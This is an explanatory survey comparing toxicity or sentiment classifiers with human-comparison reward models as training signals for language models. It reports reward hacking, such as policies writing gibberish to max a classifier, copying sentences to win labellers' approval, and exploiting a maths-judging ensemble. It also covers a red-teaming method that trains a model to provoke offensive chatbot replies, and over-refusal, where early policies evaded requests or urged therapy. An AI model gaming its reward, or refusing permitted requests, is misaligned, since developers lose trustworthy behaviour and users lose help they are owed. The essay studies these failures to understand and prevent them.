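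ROUGE can't reward a summary for being better than the reference, because a summary with a perfect score would in effect repeat the reference. A reward model doesn't have this limit. The limit matters here because the references were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, and labellers preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy to these references 61% of the time.

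The team also measured how often each scorer agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. They did this for summaries from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, once after it had only learned to imitate the references and once after PPO:

| Agreement with a labeller | Summaries before PPO | Summaries after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
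| Reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than summary length did before PPO, and no better than chance afterwards. Labellers also agreed less with one another after PPO, presumably because the better model's summaries were harder to tell apart, and this explains part of ROUGE's decline. The reward models lost accuracy too, but stayed above chance. A scorer that is only slightly better than guessing can lose that advantage entirely as the policy improves.

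Stiennon and colleagues used their own labellers for both the training comparisons and the evaluation, so the usual caution about judges applies here too. It matters less than in the sentiment test, because these labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

### How much is due to the training method?

A fair test of two rewards requires training both policies in the same way, and small differences in training can have large effects. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, provide a good example. They collected human feedback on a model's answers for a question-answering task and used Perspective API, unchanged, for a separate task of reducing toxicity. They call both of these RLHF. The paper therefore doesn't test a classifier against human comparisons, but it does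 test two ways of using the same classifier against each other.

One version gave GPT-2 a single reward at the end of each text, equal to 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score. The other gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. When these differences are added up over a whole text, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total differs from the single reward only by a constant, but the policy learns sooner which sentence raised the toxicity score.

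Wu and colleagues had each policy continue every prompt four times and took the highest toxicity score of the four. The average across prompts was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The text was also more fluent with a reward per sentence, as measured by how well a larger GPT-2 could predict it. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final score, so these numbers don't measure what readers would think. But they do show that changing only the timing of the reward can nearly double the improvement.

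The training algorithm also matters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. Its developers tested it on film reviews from the website IMDb. GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a ready-made sentiment classifier picked the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs, giving 150,000 simulated comparisons. At the same KL divergence, DPO scored higher on the classifier than PPO, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly as its reward.

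The comparisons contained no information about sentiment that the classifier lacked, so DPO's advantage must come from being better at finding high-scoring text, not from the labels. This result therefore does not contradict the earlier simulation, in which comparisons only came close to direct access. Comparing DPO on human preferences with PPO on a classifier would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the training method.

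### The classifier as simulated truth

In the IMDb test and in Ziegler and colleagues' simulation, the classifier had a different role than in earlier work. It defined success, and the researchers measured how well a method that learns from comparisons could recover that definition. Reward models learned from people can also define success. Sun and colleagues took the labels for their 12,000 runs from existing reward models, and studies of over-optimisation often treat a large reward model as the true goal and call its score the gold reward.

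A simulated labeller can score any number of texts at almost no cost, so researchers can repeat runs, which Ziegler and colleagues did five times in their simulation but not with people. They can also estimate the best achievable result and measure how far a policy falls short of it. None of this is possible when every answer has to come from a paid labeller.

But a simulated labeller leaves out much of what makes human labels difficult. It never contradicts itself, gets tired or takes shortcuts. Real labellers' standards can also change. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10, the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the policy's new outputs. To check for such changes, Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and found that labellers' preferences mostly stayed the same. A method could do very well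 with a frozen classifier as the labeller and still do badly with human labellers.

The simulation also can't reveal the classifier's mistakes, because whatever the classifier scores highly is good by definition. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their policy wrote gibberish that the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. That was a near-perfect result by the simulation's standard. The DPO developers had a milder version of this problem and switched to a larger sentiment classifier because they found the default one's rewards somewhat inaccurate. They must have been comparing the rewards with their own reading of the text, since a classifier can't be inaccurate by a standard it defines.

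The DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue had no classifier to serve as the truth, so GPT-4 chose between outputs instead. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But when asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Adding a request for concision to the prompt brought its choices closer to human ones.

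## Which is easier to exploit?

A policy exploits its reward when it produces text that scores well but isn't what the developers wanted. This can happen because the scorer misjudges text unlike its training data, or because it accurately predicts the labels but the people who gave them approved of the wrong thing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish these two causes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and illustrate the second with a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually doing so.

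Unfamiliar text should be a bigger problem for a fixed classifier than for a reward model. The classifier is trained on reviews or forum comments, so even the policy's ordinary output is somewhat unfamiliar to it. A reward model is trained on the starting model's output, so it meets unfamiliar text only as the policy moves away from that model. Flawed labels should be a bigger problem for the reward model, because its labellers judge machine text quickly, often on a vague question, and training then pushes the policy toward whatever they approve of. A classifier's labels can be flawed too. For example, toxicity detectors tend to mark down harmless sentences that mention certain groups.

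### Exploiting a classifier

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the sentiment classifier wrote gibberish that had nothing to do with the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues print two of its continuations for each of three unrelated passages from novels, and all six are the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A second policy, trained with an added entropy bonus that rewards less predictable output, wrote continuations that differed from one another but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies averaged about 8 on the classifier's log-odds scale.

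The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, which people write to be understood, so nothing in its data connected incoherent text with either label. It still had to score such text, and training the policy against it found the strings that happened to score highest. Restoring the KL penalty made the problem gradual instead of sudden. The further the researchers let the policy move from the original model, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

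A reward model trained on the starting model's fluent continuations has no word salad in its training data either. Ziegler and colleagues don't print samples from a policy trained without the penalty on human comparisons, so their experiment shows how a classifier fails but doesn't show that a reward model would have taken longer to exploit.

A classifier reward can also go wrong while every sentence stays fluent. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot, aiming to find many different failures before users did. They used a classifier to estimate the probability r that a reply is offensive, given the conversation so far. They found Perspective API inaccurate for this because it ignores the earlier turns. The reward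 was −log(1 − r), which keeps growing as r approaches 1.

Before any further training, 3.7% of 500,000 generated questions got a reply that the classifier labeled offensive. After reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty tested, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

Perez and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4 and the reward the remaining weight, which corresponds to a β of about 0.43 to 0.67 in the formula for the penalised reward. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and provocative as ones that people had been paid to write to provoke chatbots. A fairly small cut in the penalty was enough to turn a useful set of questions into variations on a single question.

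The classifier may have been correct here, since the chatbot could well have answered the invisibility question offensively that often. The developers wanted a varied set of questions, but the reward scored each question by itself, so a successful question received the same reward the thousandth time as the first. A reward model trained on comparisons between single questions would not measure variety either, so this collapse counts against both kinds of reward.

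### Exploiting the labellers

The best-documented case of flawed labels also comes from Ziegler and colleagues. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles, the team collected 60,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model as the policy changed. They told labellers to look for the important points, stated accurately, and to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but their instructions didn't mention copying.

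The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the policy's for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

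Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copying. Anyone can recognise a copied sentence at a glance, but to judge a paraphrase, a labeller has to read the source and check whether the paraphrase keeps its meaning. The agreement rates in the paper's appendix fit this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another about the best of four summaries 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. This gap would be expected if the labellers shared a habit that the researchers lacked, but the 38% has a margin of error of five points, so it is only weak evidence.

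There is something to be said for copying, though. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and counted those that made only claims supported by the source:

| Model | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate the references | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
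| Reinforcement learning only (copies most) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged two sentences into a false one. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, and the policy learned to copy from the source text, the most dependable way for a 2019 model to avoid errors. On this view the reward worked, but the developers had forgotten to ask for paraphrase.

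Ziegler and colleagues admit that accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. One reason may be that some of those summaries were very bad. The paper includes one, for a long post about a musician, that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

The next year, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On news, these labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the references, and the researchers generally agreed with the ratings when they checked them. On Reddit posts, copying did poorly, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference on 97% of posts. Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit data for quality, which may account for some of the reversal. Even so, the earlier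 labels seem to have been badly wrong about Reddit and less wrong about news than the copying suggests.

A KL penalty offers little protection against this sort of failure. Ziegler and colleagues used one, but copied sentences are fluent and the starting model already produced some. The share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% before training to 77.6% after. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help either, because it would only more accurately predict the labellers' preference for copying. Starting from a model that had first learned to imitate the reference summaries cut whole-sentence copying to 6% of posts and 30% of articles, but the labellers preferred the policy that copied on 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

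### How far can optimisation go?

Better labels let Stiennon and colleagues study the other weakness, errors on unfamiliar text. They trained a series of policies on an earlier version of their reward model, with different KL penalties, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement while people's preference for the summaries fell, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The most extreme policy was 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 18 for the team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

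Stiennon and colleagues found a weak spot in their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model without training any policy. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate was only 62.6% for the reward model, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their win rate over the reference summaries by about five percentage points, leaving the largest policy at about 65%.

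Each point on such a curve requires a new round of human judgements. To draw many curves, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. Then they optimised a policy against one of the small models and tracked the gold reward.

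Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count the starting policy's gold reward as 0. The curves fitted these formulas:

best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results for each small reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes the damage that grows with distance.

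For best-of-N, the peak follows from a line of calculus. The gold reward is αd − βd², its slope is α − 2βd, and the slope reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole gain has gone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gold reward is 0.8 there and back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

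For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or damage. Two policies with equal KL have therefore been optimised equally only if developers used the same method for both.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to text outside the range of the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so when answers have become far too long. Random error in the scores wouldn't be enough to make the gold reward fall. Suppose a score equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed. Picking high scores then means picking partly for noise, so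 on average only half of any gain in the score is a gain in the gold reward, but the gold reward still rises as the score does.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the paper warns that its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

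Surprisingly, the KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues point out that this result may depend on the training settings. It is compatible with the gibberish that came from training against the sentiment classifier, since stopping early would have prevented that too.

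Because the gold scorer is a reward model, these curves don't include the effect of flawed labels. Gao and colleagues also didn't fit a curve for a toxicity or sentiment classifier. But their small reward models stayed frozen during optimisation, as a classifier does, so a classifier's curve should have a similar shape. Its β is probably larger, because the classifier's training text is further from the policy's output, but this guess needs testing.

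### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Someone picks M pairs for comparison without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come, and the starting policy chooses among relevant responses with no information about their rewards. A new policy can then use the comparisons, but it may move at most K nats from the starting policy. On average it cannot gain more than

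σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The limit from K would apply even to a policy that knew every reward. The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best choose the winner among those 2pM. And the highest of n independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

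Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which yields nearly a full ranking. The gain then has the same form, up to a constant factor, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Both results hold when labellers make errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

So the KL budget worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had 5,000 comparisons for sentiment and 60,000 for each summarisation task. That twelvefold increase adds log 12, or about 2.5 nats, to the budget in the upper limit, and only half as much in the construction that approaches it. If every response is relevant and K is ample, the ceiling on the gain rises by about 13%, from 4.29σ to 4.84σ.

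To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The fit was somewhat looser with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

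The experiments used no human labels or reinforcement learning, but they approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

The theorem sets an upper bound but doesn't imply a decline. In the proof, the proxy scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models account for uncertainty less well, and their errors make it harmful to exceed the budget.

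Aouad and colleagues' formula can be roughly applied to classifiers, although their proofs don't cover them. Faal and colleagues' dataset has 1.4 million labelled comments, 23 times the 60,000 comparisons for summaries. If a label is treated as equivalent to a comparison, the larger dataset supports an extra 3.2 nats of optimisation. But a forum comment is seldom a plausible continuation of the policy's prompt. If comments were a thousand times less likely to be relevant than the policy's own outputs, the supported optimisation would fall by 6.9 nats, leaving the larger dataset supporting less than the smaller one. The factor of a thousand is invented, but the calculation shows why a classifier's huge training set may offer little protection against exploitation.

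### Ensembles and other defences

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several models should cancel some of those mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the main ways to combine them. Researchers have used the models' mean score, their lowest score, and scores that account for the models' uncertainty. To save computation, they have also had the models share most of one network, or averaged the parameters of several models into one.

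*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why this can work. If a proxy's average squared error against the gold reward is small on the starting model's outputs, then training on the proxy also improves the gold reward. The paper proves that averaging several proxies reduces this error and calculates how fast. But averaging can't remove errors that all the proxies share, and language models tend to share many errors.

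*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which reward models built from separately pretrained language models were more robust to optimisation than ones that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, though even they had some failures in common. The review also describes a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, which makes low disagreement poor evidence that a score is right. They attributed the weak relationship partly to having fine-tuned every member from the same language model.

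*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The policy solved school-level maths problems, and four language models from different developers judged its solutions. The reward was the average of the log-probabilities they gave to the answer "Yes". At first the policy solved more problems correctly. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the policy solved fewer. The ensemble's reward curve was smoother than a single evaluator's, but the policy still exploited it. One of the four evaluators was the policy model itself, and none had been trained on comparisons for the task, so four purpose-built reward models might have resisted exploitation for longer. The result is still hard to dismiss, because whether a maths answer is correct is not a matter of taste.

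*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a different defence for best-of-N sampling. It lowers a response's score according to how unusual the response is for the starting model, on the principle that the reward model is least reliable on unusual responses. The deduction doesn't depend on where the scorer's labels came from, so in principle it should work for a fixed classifier too.

Neither defence deals with flawed labels. Ten reward models trained on the 60,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected would presumably all reward copying, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. A deduction for unusual text would not affect copied sentences, because they are not unusual.

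### Can the two be ranked?

Any ranking of fixed classifiers and reward models by how easily they are exploited is partly a judgement, because none of these studies trains a policy on each, optimises both by the same amount and has people rate the results as optimisation increases. The sentiment contest compared two finished policies, and the best-of-N test that showed a fixed reward peaking earlier used ROUGE, which isn't a classifier.

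On unfamiliar text, the fixed classifier is probably easier to exploit, since the policy starts out further from the classifier's training data. With a frozen reward model the policy starts closer, but it can still learn to exploit the model, as the summaries at 250 nats show. When the labels are flawed, the reward model is easier to exploit, and the resulting failures are harder to notice. Anyone who reads "easily easily easily" can tell that training has gone wrong, but the people who were supposed to catch bad summaries approved of copying. Ziegler and colleagues found the policy's 96% win rate over human writers "worrisome" largely because it was implausibly high.

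## How much of the intended goal does each capture?

A reward may cover only part of what its developers wanted, even if no policy exploits it. Most developers want an assistant to answer the question, get its facts right, refuse to help with serious harm and take account of the earlier conversation. A toxicity score measures none of this. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is civil but false, and clear instructions for forging a prescription can also be civil.

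Toxicity classifiers also miss much hostile language. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective on 250 short texts they had written in ten categories, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and harmless exclamations. Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 0.36, and "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" a score of 0.67. A policy penalized according to these scores would lose more reward for the surfing remark than for the racist one. Perspective also scored all 18 harmless examples with swear words as toxic.

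At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught only 5% of the texts that people considered toxic. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the examples to fool Perspective, checked most of them against it before including them, and supplied the human scores themselves. They also tested Perspective on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, where it did better but still poorly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.48 on the tweets and 0.08 on the researchers' own examples.

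Even an accurate detector can misjudge text when it doesn't see the context. "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses" is insulting, but replacing "nice houses" with "squalor" turns the sentence into a defence of the poor. If a person wrote the first seven words and the policy wrote the rest, a classifier that receives only the policy's words can't tell which ending makes the sentence insulting, because neither is toxic by itself. The example comes from the instructions for human raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021).

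### What happened when toxicity scores fell almost to zero?

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind studied what happens to a language model when existing methods lower its toxicity scores as far as they can. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three methods. In the first, they removed every page that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. In the second, the model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate BERT classifier picked the first with a score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The third was PPLM, the word-by-word steering method.

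The table gives the share of prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25, by Perspective's scores:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Filtered training pages (threshold 0.05) | 41% | 17% |
| Filtered outputs | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Human raters' average toxicity ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each of 300 continuations per model. The text also stayed readable, as the shares of continuations that raters found grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt changed by at most four percentage points.

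But after strong detoxification, a high Perspective score was a much weaker sign of toxicity. Raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One, a description of a Belgian-style beer, scored 0.90. An advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95, possibly because both instruments' names contain the letters of a swear word. The evidence is thin for the most heavily detoxified model, which produced only three texts in this range for raters to judge.

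Part of this happens because a classifier's flags become less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags 4 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones, so only 29% are correct. Pushing the score down further would then mostly remove harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

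Much of that text concerned minorities. The standard model used the word "gay" in 0.7% of its continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered pages, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. The figure for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read a small sample of 50 flagged texts and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. The 30.2% is a share of a much smaller number of flagged texts, so it doesn't mean that the model wrote about gay people more often. These results do suggest that lowering the score further would have suppressed text about minorities, some of it harmless.

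### Whose language does detoxification remove?

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted human-written text, using the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) per token. The loss is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. A model that gives a kind of text a low probability will seldom write it and will probably understand it less well.

With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 34% on the web pages with the highest toxicity scores, as hoped, and by 7% on those with the lowest. It also rose unevenly across harmless subjects. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model's loss was almost the same for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among sentences about different ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for those about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted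 best. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

Perspective's scores suggest the reason. It gave 27.9% of the African American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, it also scored continuations of the African American English tweets as more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found no such difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 for African American English prompts and 0.10 for the others before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards, with margins of error larger than these gaps. Humans rated only 100 continuations per group, but much of the difference between the dialects seems to have come from the scorer.

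The loss can also hide damage. Take a filter that lets a flagged text through with a tiny probability ε and otherwise makes the model start again. The filtered model then gives every text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ log(1/ε)/n

With ε at one in 100 million and a text of 500 tokens, the increase in loss is at most 0.04. A filter that flagged every mention of an actress would therefore remove actresses almost completely from the model's output but barely change the loss on articles about them. So a small rise in loss for one group doesn't rule out bias, although a large rise is good evidence of it.

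In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They tested PPLM, output filtering, further training on non-toxic comments, and GeDi, which adjusts the model's probabilities using those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data. PPLM multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

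Xu and colleagues tested some tweets in pairs, each with an original in African American English and a person's rewrite in white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the originals than on the rewrites, and with GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was nearly 400 times higher. They also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with ordinary GPT-2's. The workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in white-aligned English.

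Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in toxicity datasets. Annotators who don't know the dialect sometimes mistake it for rudeness. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the words for these groups appear disproportionately in comments that annotators rightly call toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, and every method that relies on the classifier or its training data inherits the error.

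Neither paper uses reinforcement learning, which limits what they show about classifier rewards. Filtering removes text from a model's training data, whereas a policy starts from a model already trained on such text, and the KL penalty limits how far training can move it from that model. The size of the damage could therefore be quite different.

Its direction should be the same, though. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.36, and the others 0.26. Suppose two wordings of one reply had the same 0.10 gap, and the reward were 1 minus the toxicity score. Training would then multiply the odds in favour of the mainstream wording by exp(0.10/β), according to the formula for the best policy. That factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 148 at β = 0.02.

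### Can a less biased classifier solve the problem?

Faal and colleagues designed their toxicity classifier in response to both papers. They trained one BERT network on six tasks. The main task was to detect toxicity, and another was to identify its type, such as an insult or a threat. The other four were to recognise which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentioned, using about 405,000 comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled for this. They hoped that training the network to recognise mentions of a group separately would make it less likely to confuse them with toxicity. They trained it on the five harder tasks first and added toxicity detection later.

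They then used the toxicity output as the reward for the smallest GPT-2. On toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation in 20 fell from 70% to 4%. They also tried prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences about particular groups:

| Prompts about | GPT-2 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% |
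| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% |

The gap between African and European Americans disappeared. The figures for Asian and European Americans had been the same, but the figure for Asian Americans ended up nearly twice as high, though both were low by then.

These improvements are large, but they are all in Perspective's scores, and no people rated the text. The reward classifier's training comments and Perspective both come from Jigsaw, so the two scorers probably share some mistakes. If both wrongly flag a phrase, a policy that learns to avoid it will get a lower toxicity score from Perspective without making its text less toxic.

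The design also leaves out the comparison that would test its main idea. Faal and colleagues' classifier had a higher F1 score on comments than one trained on toxicity alone (0.89 against 0.77). But they didn't compare the two classifiers' false alarms for each group or train a policy with the simpler one. PPO might have lowered the toxicity scores just as much with either classifier.

A policy can also have low toxicity and still be unable to write about a group. Given the opening "Two Asian girls are talking about", the trained policy continued with a film, its studio and "the remaining key players in the project". The continuation is inoffensive, but it doesn't mention the girls. Faal and colleagues report the perplexity of the policy's own continuations, which stayed close to GPT-2's or fell for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. Low perplexity means that the generated text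 is predictable, which can be true of bland text. Unlike the two earlier papers, theirs didn't measure how well the policy could still predict what members of these groups write.

### How much do human comparisons capture?

A labeller comparing two replies can consider anything they notice, including usefulness, accuracy, tone and the earlier conversation. InstructGPT shows that some of this reaches the policy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. They had no classifier for truth, but their labellers preferred accurate answers often enough for the policy to learn that preference.

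When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. This is what one would expect if human comparisons mainly taught the model to follow instructions.

Scores on two tests of social bias did not improve significantly either. Winogender checks whether a model links occupations with a particular gender, and CrowS-Pairs checks whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one about a different group.

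Comparing the two rewards on toxicity alone is misleading. The classifier would look better, because Faal and colleagues reduced their measure of toxicity by more than nine tenths, although on a much smaller model and with different prompts. But in the human ratings from the InstructGPT evaluation, the least toxic model was an intermediate one that OpenAI had trained only to imitate written demonstrations. Its continuations also followed least well from the prompt, and raters liked them least.

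Comparisons can leave out just as much as a classifier if developers ask labellers a narrow question. For harmlessness, Anthropic's workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" is almost never the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that some of their early policies had learned this too well, and would recommend therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. In a follow-up paper later that year, Anthropic attributed its assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. (A safety classifier used as a reward can also produce needless refusals.)

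The workers' choices were reasonable answers to the question they had been asked, but that question left out usefulness, much as a toxicity score does. Anthropic's separate helpfulness comparisons pushed the policy back toward usefulness. The developers then had to decide how much of each kind of data to use, and no labeller had been asked how much risk a given amount of help is worth.

### How far do labellers agree?

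People who can consider everything may weigh it differently, so one might expect comparisons to be noisier than toxicity labels. The published agreement rates are hard to compare directly, because two people who guess agree 25% of the time on the best of four texts and 50% of the time on the better of two. This formula puts them on one scale, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

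| Who agreed, and on what | Observed | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with labellers, best of four for sentiment | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other, best of four | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with labellers, better of two summaries | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other, better of two summaries | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

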